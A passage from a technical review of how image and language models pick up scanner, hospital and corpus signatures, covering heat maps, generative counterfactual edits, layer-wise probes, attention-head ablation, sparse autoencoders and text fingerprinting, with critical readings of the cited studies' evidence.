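Heat maps can expose the same kind of cue in a foundation model. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined the medical model PubMedCLIP with a method that shows how much each pair of image regions contributes to the similarity of two embeddings. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from written annotations on both images. A classifier trained on the embeddings correctly cleared every X-ray from the NIH but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative X-rays from the online repository that had supplied the positives. The researchers attribute these errors to the annotations, although any other feature shared by the repository's X-rays could have the same effect.

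### Cues that are everywhere

Noise, compression and sharpening affect every part of an image. Suppose a tag of 20 × 20 pixels adds 4 to a score, and a faint noise pattern across an image of 224 × 224 pixels also adds 4. The tag contributes 0.01 for each of its 400 pixels, while the noise contributes about 0.00008 for each of 50,176 pixels, so a heat map scaled to show the tag would not visibly show the noise. If the noise were the only cue, the whole map would be faintly lit, including the lungs, and a viewer could easily conclude that the network was examining the lungs. In Zech and colleagues' region maps, most regions of a film could identify its hospital, which suggests that many apparatus signatures are spread across the image in this way.

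Kauffmann and colleagues found such a cue in a program that detects faulty products by flagging photographs whose pixels differ too much from those of all the flawless examples. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the defects, but some of the score came from the background for no visible reason. The researchers then made the program convert each image into frequencies and back, which left the output unchanged but let them divide the score among frequencies as well as pixels. The background contribution came mainly from high frequencies, which carry the finest detail.

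The researchers tested whether this mattered by switching to a better method of shrinking the photographs that smooths away such detail. The share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The products were the same, so the change in processing caused the loss. A frequency map exposed this cue because the cue was concentrated in one range of frequencies, much as the tag was in one corner. The researchers still had to choose a form of map in which the cue would stand out.

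### Testing heat maps on planted cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a cue the user does not already suspect. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

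To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network defective if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class. They called it normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every class and all three cues.

They then compared the heat maps from four gradient-based methods, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The bone-age results were as follows, with ranges covering the four methods:

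| Maps compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Defective network on images with the cue, and an ideal map showing only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Defective and normal networks, on images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Defective and normal networks, on images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row shows that the maps located the tag but not the blur. The blur result is less certain than it looks, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. The ideal map may also be wrong for blur, since a network could detect blur at the boundary between the sharp hand and the blurred background.

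The second row represents a user who has no images containing the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. For three of the four methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. But separately trained networks may produce different maps even when both are normal, and a user with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

Maps can also raise false alarms. When a normal network received an X-ray with a tag, its map still resembled the ideal map for a defective network, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61. For dogs, the scores were 0.73 to 0.81. A highlighted hospital marker therefore doesn't by itself show that the network depends on it.

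The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible spurious cues, people who saw heat maps gave the defective classifier a median of 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only its predictions. With a warning, the medians were the same. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received a warning and the results of a concept test. This test measures how strongly the output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, so it can reveal the tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

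*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. It also evaluates them by comparing networks that rely on a cue with networks that don't, so a positive result shows that the two groups' explanations differ detectably. Someone with a single network may still be unable to recognise the difference.

### Ranking regions instead of looking at them

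One response is to replace the viewer with a statistical comparison. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced a method called OSCAR, which compares the heat maps of three networks:

- the test network, which predicts the label and may have learned a shortcut
- the baseline network, which predicts the same label but learned from data in which the suspected attribute and the label are nearly unrelated
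- the attribute network, which predicts the attribute itself

OSCAR divides every image into the same regions and ranks them by their average attribution. For each network, it takes the median rank of each region across all the test images. It then fits a straight line that predicts the test network's ranks from the baseline's and keeps the errors, e(test). After doing the same for the attribute network, it calculates

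partial correlation = correlation between e(test) and e(attribute)

A high value means that, compared with the baseline, the test network gives extra weight to the regions that help identify the attribute.

Achara and colleagues tried this on hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The attribute was always gender or sex. For the faces, the test network's training set had 4,975 images of blonde women, 4,975 of men with other hair colours, and only 25 from each of the other two groups. Across two network designs and several ways of dividing the images, the partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for faces and 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays. It was 0.89 for the brain scans.

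As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose at the same time, which supports the view that the correlation tracks reliance on the attribute. A probe was a less dependable measure of that reliance. With one network design, it predicted sex from the X-ray embeddings almost as well after balanced training (AUC 0.909) as after the most unbalanced training (0.924). With the other design, the AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.758 as the training data became balanced.

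The researchers also reduced the weight of the implicated regions when the network made its predictions. With one design, this raised accuracy in the worst group for faces from 20.8% to 74.8%, whereas shuffled maps left it at about 21%. For X-rays, it rose from 25.9% to 30.3% with one design and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% with the other. Knowing the cue's location helped much more for faces, where gender shows in particular places, than for X-rays, where the signs of sex seem to be spread out.

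OSCAR can compare patterns too faint for a viewer to interpret, but it would have nothing to rank if a cue were equally strong in every region. Two networks may also rely on the same region for different reasons. The significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but the maps are coarse and neighbouring regions have similar scores, so the p-values are probably too small.

The method requires someone to name the attribute and supply labels for it, but not to mark the shortcut in the images. To apply the method to hospitals, researchers would also need sick and healthy patients from each hospital to train the baseline network.

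### Measuring the effect of an edit

A counterfactual edit changes one thing in an image and leaves the rest as it was. If x is the original and x′ the edited image, the effect is

effect = f(x′) − f(x)

Researchers can directly measure how much a model uses a feature by editing that feature in an image and comparing the model's outputs. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the side markers on two X-rays. Cutting and pasting can change a marker but not a scanner's effects on an image, so researchers have begun to use image generators for such edits.

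In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to redraw a chest X-ray as if another manufacturer's machine had taken it. The generator encodes what is particular to that X-ray, then rebuilds the image from the same code and the other manufacturer's name. They then compared how the performance of 18 pneumonia classifiers changed on the edited X-rays with how it changed on real X-rays from the other manufacturer, matched for age and pneumonia rate.

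The change predicted by the edits had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best simple alteration. The 0.93 may be partly due to pooling two shifts, since performance fell on one manufacturer's films and rose on the other's. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was more moderate, at 0.49. In mammograms, the edits predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size. These checks against real films make the edits more credible, although films from different machines also show different patients.

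### Adding a disease to a normal X-ray

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) edited the signs of disease in chest X-rays instead of the signs of the machine. Their editor, also called RoentMod, takes an X-ray and a short text such as "left upper lobe mass", partly covers the image with noise, and then removes the noise, guided by the text. A radiologist and a trainee judged 93% of 800 edited films realistic. For the six conditions in the main experiment, they found the requested condition in 89% to 99% of the films. They saw no unedited films for comparison, which may have made them lenient.

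Cooke and colleagues took films with no reported disease and made six edited versions of each, every one with a different addition: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (oedema), fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass. They ran four existing models on the original and edited films and converted each output to its percentile among that model's predictions for the whole collection.

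Adding one disease also changed the predictions for the others. In ElixrB, a foundation model from Google, predictions for pneumonia and oedema rose most, by 58 to 75 percentile points. Predictions changed least overall in Ark+, a foundation model trained on six collections, but adding a lung mass still raised them for every condition by 20 to 58 points. Both models tended to predict oedema whichever disease the researchers added. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another.

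### Other reasons for the movement

Some of the movement may be justified, because diseases occur together. Suppose oedema affects 2% of people with a normal heart and 10% of people with an enlarged one. If the lungs on a film are ambiguous, adding an enlarged heart should raise the predicted probability of oedema from 2% to 10%. If the lungs are clear enough to lower the odds by a factor of 50, the probability should rise only from 0.04% to 0.2%. That small change could still move the film up many percentiles if most films have very low scores, so a large jump in percentile need not change any diagnosis. But co-occurrence poorly explains some results, such as a change in the prediction for hernia after oedema is added.

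The editor also adds unrequested diseases. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the films meant to show oedema, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show each of the other conditions. In the NIH collection, the rate is 2.4%. A model that raises its prediction for an enlarged heart on such a film may be right. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) describes a related problem in chest X-rays, where a standard way of strengthening an edit to a finding also changed the patient's apparent race and sex.

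Even a perfect disease edit would leave traces of the editor, because editors like RoentMod rebuild the image with an autoencoder. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) passed real photographs through such an autoencoder, with no other change, and used the results to train a detector of generated images. This works because every image the generator makes goes through the same final step. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the copies had no visible difference in content from the originals but had acquired the generator's high-frequency pattern.

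In the notation of the first section, the edit was supposed to change only the world, W, but it also changed the apparatus, A. RoentMod's comparison of unedited and edited films cannot separate the two effects. Predictions of oedema appeared whichever disease the researchers added, as a reaction to the editor's signature would, but the unrequested diseases could also explain that pattern. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that changes invisible to human readers may have affected their test.

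A new network trained on real and synthetic films together reacted much less to the added diseases. For five of the six conditions, its AUC on Spanish films was 1 to 11 points higher than that of a similar network trained only on real NIH films. The improvement is useful, but it doesn't identify what caused the original reaction. Training on edited films can also teach a network to ignore traces of the editing, and the synthetic films added many more examples of disease.

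### Control edits

Several control edits would help separate these explanations:

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Run the film through the editor at the same settings, but ask for a normal film | The editor's signature |
| Sham edit | Make a harmless change of similar size in the same place | A reaction to any local change |
| Reversal | Add the disease, then remove it | Lasting changes that nobody requested |
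| Screened edit | Keep only films in which radiologists, unaware of the request, find that disease and no other | Additional diseases |

The null edit is the most important, because it keeps the disease the same and changes the apparatus. The effect of the disease is then

effect = f(disease edit) − f(null edit)

Suppose a film's oedema score is at the 10th percentile before editing, the 45th after a null edit, and the 60th after the editor adds a lung mass. The original comparison would attribute the full 50-point rise to the mass, but 35 points would come from the editor. Radiologists should also check the null edits, in case the editor adds a disease even when the request is for a normal film.

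Researchers can use real films to test whether the remaining movement in the model's prediction is justified. Among patients with a lung mass, they can compare the average predicted probability of oedema with the share who have it. If the two agree, the model has learned a real association. They can then count the false alarms among patients with a mass but no oedema. If false alarms are more common in this group than among patients with neither condition, the association may be causing errors.

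Cooke and colleagues have collected X-rays that could be used for a test without edited images. To check how well RoentMod preserves anatomy, they found 3,261 pairs of NIH films in which a person with a normal X-ray developed one of the six conditions within two years. All the films have the same beam direction. Running the four models on these pairs would show whether their predictions for other diseases also change when the new disease is real, though the patient may also have acquired tubes or other diseases by the second film.

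## Layers, attention heads and sparse features

Heat maps and edits relate an image to a network's output but don't show the steps in between. Researchers can record the numbers that each stage of a network produces and look for the stage, or part of a stage, that carries a trace of the apparatus. If the trace is in a few identifiable parts, an auditor can check for those parts in a new network or switch them off.

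### Probes at every depth

A layer-wise probe is a linear probe attached to an intermediate layer instead of the final embedding. Comparing probes at successive depths shows how early in the network a simple formula could predict something. Stojnić and colleagues used such probes to predict the compression setting of photographs. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, trained theirs to predict a disease, and looked for signs of a shortcut in how confident the predictions were. Their measure is the distance between a predicted probability p and 0.5. Averaged over a set of films, it is

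confidence = average of |p − 0.5|

Two films with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 are 0.4 and 0.3 away from 0.5, so their average confidence is (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.5. A shortcut is usually easier to recognise than a disease, so if a network has learned a shortcut, confident predictions should be possible from an earlier layer.

Boland and colleagues trained networks on about 2,900 chest X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. One network received the original films, while the others received films with an artificial mark that coincided perfectly with the diagnosis: faint random noise over the whole film, a small square in a fixed position, or a small square in a varying position. In the test films, each mark was equally common among sick and healthy patients.

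With the noise, the probes were far more confident from the earliest layers onwards than those on the clean network. With the squares, the difference became large only in the later layers. The researchers think this is because early layers can directly pick out the fine pixel patterns that make up noise, whereas a square takes more processing to recognise. Later layers also give a probe more numbers to work with, which alone may raise its confidence. Comparison with a clean network of the same design at the same depth removes this effect.

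These networks also used the marks. Boland and colleagues measured the share of collapsed lungs each network found when the mark matched the training pattern and when it contradicted it. The two shares differed by 100 percentage points for the noise and the fixed square, and by 99 for the moving square. For the clean network, the differences were 13, 2 and 2 points. The confidence curves therefore come from networks that certainly depended on the marks, but the marks were perfectly linked to disease, a stronger link than in most real collections.

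Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, looked for the same pattern with real cues in MedCLIP. They attached 17 probes to its frozen image encoder, one after each of the 16 blocks and one at the end. They trained the probes to detect a collapsed lung in the NIH films, then a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart in the Spanish PadChest collection. One cue was the chest drain that Zech and colleagues had warned about. A drain is part of the patient's treatment, not the apparatus, but like a hospital marker it occupies a small part of the film. The other cue was the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, which could affect the whole film.

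In the NIH films, confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for films with a collapsed lung and stayed below 0.25 for the rest. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as a localised cue appearing late. However, confidence also rose for patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, so the probes may simply begin to detect the collapsed lung at block 13.

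Among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher when the film showed a drain. This is also hard to interpret, because confidence is the distance from 0.5 in either direction, so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 both give a confidence of 0.2. If a drain misleads the model, it should raise the predicted probability of a collapsed lung for these patients. When that probability starts below 0.5, confidence will fall at first and rise only after the probability passes 0.5. Plotting the probabilities would show which way they moved. A program produced the drain labels for these patients, and three of the five films that the researchers inspected showed a drain that the labels had missed.

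For collapsed lungs in PadChest, confidence jumped at block 3, as it might for a diffuse cue. For enlarged hearts, the curves for the two manufacturers hardly differed. The training data may explain why the two conditions gave different results. About half the films came from each manufacturer, but Philips machines had taken 219 of the 248 films with a collapsed lung, compared with 3,190 of the 6,224 with an enlarged heart. Ranking the training films by manufacturer alone would give an AUC of about 0.69 for collapsed lungs and 0.51 for enlarged hearts, so recognising the machine would help a probe only on the first task.

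Even so, the evidence for an early scanner cue is thin. The test set had only four collapsed lungs from the other manufacturer, and confidence jumped at block 3 for both manufacturers' films. The other manufacturer's films also have an "R" marker in the corner, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the curves cannot show whether the cue is diffuse or localised. There is also no clean version of MedCLIP for comparison. Because the encoder was frozen, only the probes could learn a link between machine and disease, so the curves show what can be read at each depth, not what MedCLIP uses.

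### A head that attends to the corner

Attention heads are smaller components than layers. A vision transformer, the type of network that contains them, cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. It also keeps a summary entry for the whole image, from which a classifier usually makes its prediction. In every layer, several attention heads add information from the patches to this summary. Leaving aside the share that the summary gives to itself, each head computes

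head output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the information the head takes from patch i, and aᵢ is the weight, or attention, it gives to that patch. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 attention heads of ViT-Base/16, a model that divides each image into 196 patches. On a chest X-ray with text in the top left corner, one head in the eighth layer gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch of that text. No other head gave any patch more than 12.4%, and an equal division would give each patch 0.5%.

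In 123 of 200 films from a COVID-19 collection (62%), the head's average attention to the nine patches in the top left corner was more than twice its average attention to the 36 central patches, where the lungs usually are. The ratio of the two averaged 57.5 for these films and 0.77 for the others. The same head's ratio was also above 2 for 79% of 200 NIH films, and two other vision transformers each had a head with a ratio above 2 for at least 80% of the COVID-19 films.

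The researchers then covered the corner with flat grey, but the head's attention to it increased, apparently because the grey square contrasted with its surroundings. So they used inpainting, which fills a region with texture that continues from the area around it. Attention to the corner then fell in 158 of the 200 films. In the 123 films with a high ratio, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, while in the others it hardly changed (0.99).

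The experiment shows that the contents of the corner affect where this head attends, but not that the head recognises text. A grey square also attracted it, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi describe it as a detector of contrast in the corner. Most of its attention may not have moved to the lungs, because a factor of 1.52 alone would lower a ratio of 57.5 only to about 38.

The head comes from a model trained on ordinary photographs, so it cannot have developed because corner text predicted a disease. Text in the corner is common in photographs too, like the source tags on the horse pictures. The head responded to the corner before any medical training, just as the manufacturer signatures were already present in general-purpose embeddings.

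Medical training did not remove the head's response to text. After Muhumuza and Kalenzi retrained every layer on 200 chest films, 121 of the 123 films that had a high ratio before training still had one. They argue that training reinforces the response because the text predicts disease, but the evidence is weak. The share of films above the threshold rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, an increase of two films, while the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2. A short run on 200 films may have left the head largely unchanged.

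### What ablation can and cannot show

Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested whether a diagnosis depends on the head by using ablation, which means switching off a component and checking whether the output changes. They set the head's output to zero in two public classifiers that others had built from the same type of model. In one of them, they also removed three heads at once. If the diagnosis depended on corner text through these heads, removing them should have changed more labels among the films with a high ratio.

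| Classifier | Heads removed | Labels changed, high-ratio films | Labels changed, other films | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five diagnoses | 1 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia only | 1 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Five diagnoses | 3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

The two groups did not differ significantly in any row. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network encodes the text redundantly, so other components supply it when these heads are gone. They add that the result for three heads rules out the alternative that the signal has little influence on the diagnosis.

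The ablation result does not rule out that the network uses the text, because a network that uses it and one that ignores it can give the same result. Suppose ten heads carry a trace of the text. In one network, later layers add 2 to the pneumonia score if any of the ten carries the trace. In another, later layers give the trace no weight. Removing three of the heads changes neither network's score. Twice as many labels changed when three heads were removed as when one was, which shows that ablation disturbs the network, but these changes were at least as common in the films without a high ratio.

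Redundancy is plausible. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a language model gets a fact wrong. But the simpler explanation is that the trace is encoded and not used, which doesn't require any undiscovered carriers. The formula for a head's output also allows a third possibility, that the head gives a patch a large weight aᵢ but adds almost nothing from it to its output because vᵢ is small.

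The ablation results are also too imprecise to exclude a modest effect. Removing one head changed six labels among the 123 high-ratio films and four among the other 77. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −7 to +6 percentage points. The two additional heads were weaker candidates because, although they met a threshold for concentrated attention, neither gave more than about 9% of its attention to any one patch.

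Editing the film would distinguish between the explanations. Muhumuza and Kalenzi inpainted the corners but measured only the head's attention, not the diagnosis. In the example with ten heads, erasing the text would lower the first network's score by 2 and leave the second's unchanged, whichever heads carried the trace. Researchers could run the same classifiers on each film before and after inpainting, and inpaint a corner without text as a control. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that output-level testing cannot detect this shortcut, but they did not report this comparison, which is itself an output-level test.

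If the edit did change the diagnosis, the researchers could then test which attention heads were responsible. Suppose a film scores 3.0 with the text and 1.0 without it. The researchers could run the edited film again, but replace one head's output with its output for the original film. If the score rises to 1.5, that head alone can restore a quarter of the effect. Repeating this with other heads, singly and in groups, would show whether several heads carry the effect redundantly.

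### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

A head may carry several kinds of information at once, and so may each number in an embedding. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate them. The version that Witte and colleagues used in EXPOSE turns an embedding z of 768 numbers into a list h of 3,840 features, then rebuilds the embedding from the list:

h = ReLU(W₁(z − b₁) + b₂)

ẑ = W₂h + b₁

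ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training chooses the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

loss = (squared distance between ẑ and z) + λ × (sum of the features in h)

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second penalises every active feature, which favours descriptions that use few of them. For example, two features that point along the axes can rebuild the embedding (3, 4) with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. One feature that points in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If (3, 4) occurs often, training will tend to give it a feature of its own.

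Neither term refers to scanners or tissue. The method relies on the hope that a scanner's effect is a recurring pattern of this kind and ends up in features separate from those for the tissue.

To test this, Witte and colleagues used 8,141 small samples of prostate tissue, each scanned on two machines. They trained the SAE on embeddings of both sets of scans, averaged the features over each sample, and trained a linear classifier to identify the machine. A positive weight in this classifier points to the second machine and a negative weight to the first. They ranked the features by weight and set the top-ranked ones to zero. They then trained another linear classifier on the remaining features, using only scans from the first machine, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

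They tested it on new patients' samples from both scanners and on four sets that played no part in the training. The AUCs were as follows:

| Test images | Original embedding | All SAE features | 256 features removed | 3,500 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| Second scanner | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Tissue from another part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
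| Thin slices (1 µm instead of 2.5) | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thick slices (10 µm) | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Long staining (40 and 10 minutes instead of 4 and 1⅓) | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

On the two scanners, removing 256 features gave an average gain of 0.012 over the original embedding. But 0.009 of this came from switching to the SAE with nothing removed, so the removal itself added about 0.003. The method also had little to repair, since the classifier trained only on the first scanner did slightly better on the second with the original embedding. The scanner signature was encoded but did not visibly harm the ranking of patients, although a constant shift in the scores would not change the AUC.

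On the other four sets, the average AUC exceeded the original embedding's only when the researchers removed at least 3,000 of the 3,840 features. The gain was about 0.003 with 3,000 removed and 0.007 with 3,500. Prediction from thin slices was worse with the SAE no matter how many features they removed, though the baseline for this set also varied considerably between runs. The SAE was trained only on slices of normal thickness and may have lost information that is useful in thinner ones.

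The result for 3,500 features is hard to attribute to removing scanner information. Witte and colleagues removed features in order from the most positive weight to the most negative, so the 340 that remained should include the strongest indicators of the first scanner. The other four sets all came from that scanner. They also tried ranking features by the absolute value of the weight, which would leave those least connected with either scanner. On the validation data, removing 3,500 features this way lowered the AUC from about 0.71 to 0.69 on both scanners. The remaining features may be uninformative for another reason, such as rarely being active, but the comparison does not support the idea that scanner-neutral features predict best.

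Another possible explanation is that a classifier with 340 inputs is less likely to overfit its training data than one with 3,840. Removing 3,500 features at random would test this. The published comparison with random removal covers DoRI, the neighbour-based robustness score, but not the AUC.

Pictures of the tissue that most activated each feature suggest why it is hard to separate the scanner's effects cleanly from the tissue's. The features with the largest scanner weights often responded to the same tissue in both scans, and some also responded to the empty background. A feature that follows the tissue but has a higher value on one machine reflects both the tissue and the scanner, so removing it discards information about both. Features that predicted relapse tended to have small scanner weights, which is better evidence that the two kinds of information are at least partly separate.

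The paired scans would allow researchers to rank features more directly than the classifier's weights do. If two features carry the same scanner trace, a classifier can give all the weight to one of them, so that the other looks harmless. With two scans of each sample, researchers can calculate an intraclass correlation for each feature separately. Witte and colleagues did plot the differences between paired scans, and these agreed well with the classifier's weights.

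### Repeatability of sparse features

An SAE is a measuring instrument, so the test-retest question applies to it too. Its weights start from random values, and a second training run on the same data can produce a different list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in these starting values. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with the penalty described above were more repeatable than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features. EXPOSE uses the more repeatable type, but this doesn't establish how many of its scanner features would reappear in a second run.

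Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses. In an audit, then, failing to find a scanner feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the network has none.

A feature that doesn't reappear when an SAE is retrained is not necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in a separately trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually, but together they tended to occupy the same regions of the activity in every run.

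For example, one person may describe positions on a map by distance north and east, and another by distance north-east and south-east. The two pairs have no direction in common, but each can describe every position on the map. If a scanner shifts embeddings due north, the shift appears in one feature of the first description and in both features of the second. An auditor who examines individual features will therefore get different answers from the two descriptions, but examining the whole plane will give the same answer for both.

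Grouping features before drawing conclusions is therefore a sensible precaution. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs for each of 11 image encoders and clustered each SAE's features into 3,000 groups. They then measured how closely the best-matching group followed each of 52 cell types, which they located by measuring gene activity in the same tissue sections. The encoders' ranking was stable across the five runs. All eight pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, while the three models trained on ordinary images scored between 0.214 and 0.232.

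A different instrument measured the genes, so this comparison also has an independent check on the world. A group that closely follows a cell type across a tissue section is probably responding to the tissue. But the score includes no test in which only the scanner or stain changes, so a group could score well and still shift between laboratories. The ranking of encoders can also be stable even if the individual groups differ each time.

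Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that features are meaningful. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images. As a control, they also trained SAEs on embeddings from a version of one model with random weights. The control SAEs explained up to 91.5% of the variance in its embeddings, close to the best figure for the trained model (94.1%). But classifiers that used the control features to identify anatomy had AUCs of only 0.606 to 0.651, compared with 0.907 for the trained model's own embeddings. Automatic descriptions of the features from the trained models included scan type and imaging plane as well as anatomy, so these SAEs found regularities of both the apparatus and the body.

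### Using the network's own neurons

Researchers can instead study the network's own neurons, which are the same however often they look, so the problem of random starting values disappears. This approach fell out of favour because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly mistaken. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, and estimates that roughly 90% of these cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. It warns that the figure depends on how one treats weak activity and on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

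A neuron that detects one clear thing is easier to inspect, but that thing may be a hospital marker. Inspection is also slow if many neurons are involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured, for 23 language models, how many neurons are needed per token (a word or part of a word) to keep a model's predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

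Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks into understandable components. The team now focuses on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating particular cases of unwanted behaviour.

The neuron studies concern language models and do not test for scanners or hospitals. The closest they come to an apparatus audit is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), where Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as a classifier trained on such examples. When the scanner or hospital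 is recorded, an ordinary source probe is therefore probably still the better detector. Neurons and sparse features may be more useful for signatures that nobody has labelled.

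## Language models: the fact or the record of it

A language model learns about the world from text, so its measuring apparatus includes the writer of the text, the program that extracted it from a web page or a sensor log, and the filter that kept it in the training corpus. When people use the model, the apparatus also includes the wording of the prompt. A feature that seems to track whether a statement is true may therefore track how people usually write true statements.

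### Fingerprints of corpora and writers

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) studied seven open training collections, all drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each collection's makers extracted the text, removed duplicates and filtered out poor pages in their own way. A small language model learned to identify which of three similarly processed collections (C4, FineWeb or RefinedWeb) a text came from. It was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose between, it was right for about 87% of texts, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%.

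The collections share an archive, so their differences come largely from the makers' choices. But those choices also affect what the texts are about. One collection keeps mostly educational pages, for example. To find out what the classifier was using, Mansour and Heckel altered the texts from C4 and FineWeb and trained new classifiers on the results:

| What remained of each text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
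| Everything | 87.4% |
| A rewrite, sentence by sentence, in the same layout | 83.2% |
| A freer rewrite | 79.5% |
| A rewrite with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| The original words without line breaks, lists or extra spaces | 72.4% |
| How often each word occurs | 63.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 50.0% |

Exact wording seems to matter less than layout, but neither explains the whole fingerprint.

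The writer can also be a language model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. New classifiers still reached 88.9% when the words were shuffled and 73.1% when only the formatting remained.

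Rewording removed little of this signature. Classifier accuracy was 91.4% after another model paraphrased the answers and 91.8% after translation into Chinese. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the models differ in what they say as well as how they say it. However, a paraphrase or translation can keep the layout and the order of the points. One-paragraph summaries are better evidence because they lose most of both, and a classifier still identified the source of 58.1% of them.

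These signatures also pass to models that learn from the text. Mansour and Heckel generated text from three models, each trained on a different web collection. A classifier trained only on the original web pages matched 89.2% of the generated texts to the right collection, almost the same as its accuracy on the pages themselves (89.8%). Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

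Reproducing a style does no harm by itself. It would matter more if a model's internal signals about facts, which researchers study with truth probes, also followed the style.

### Probes for truth

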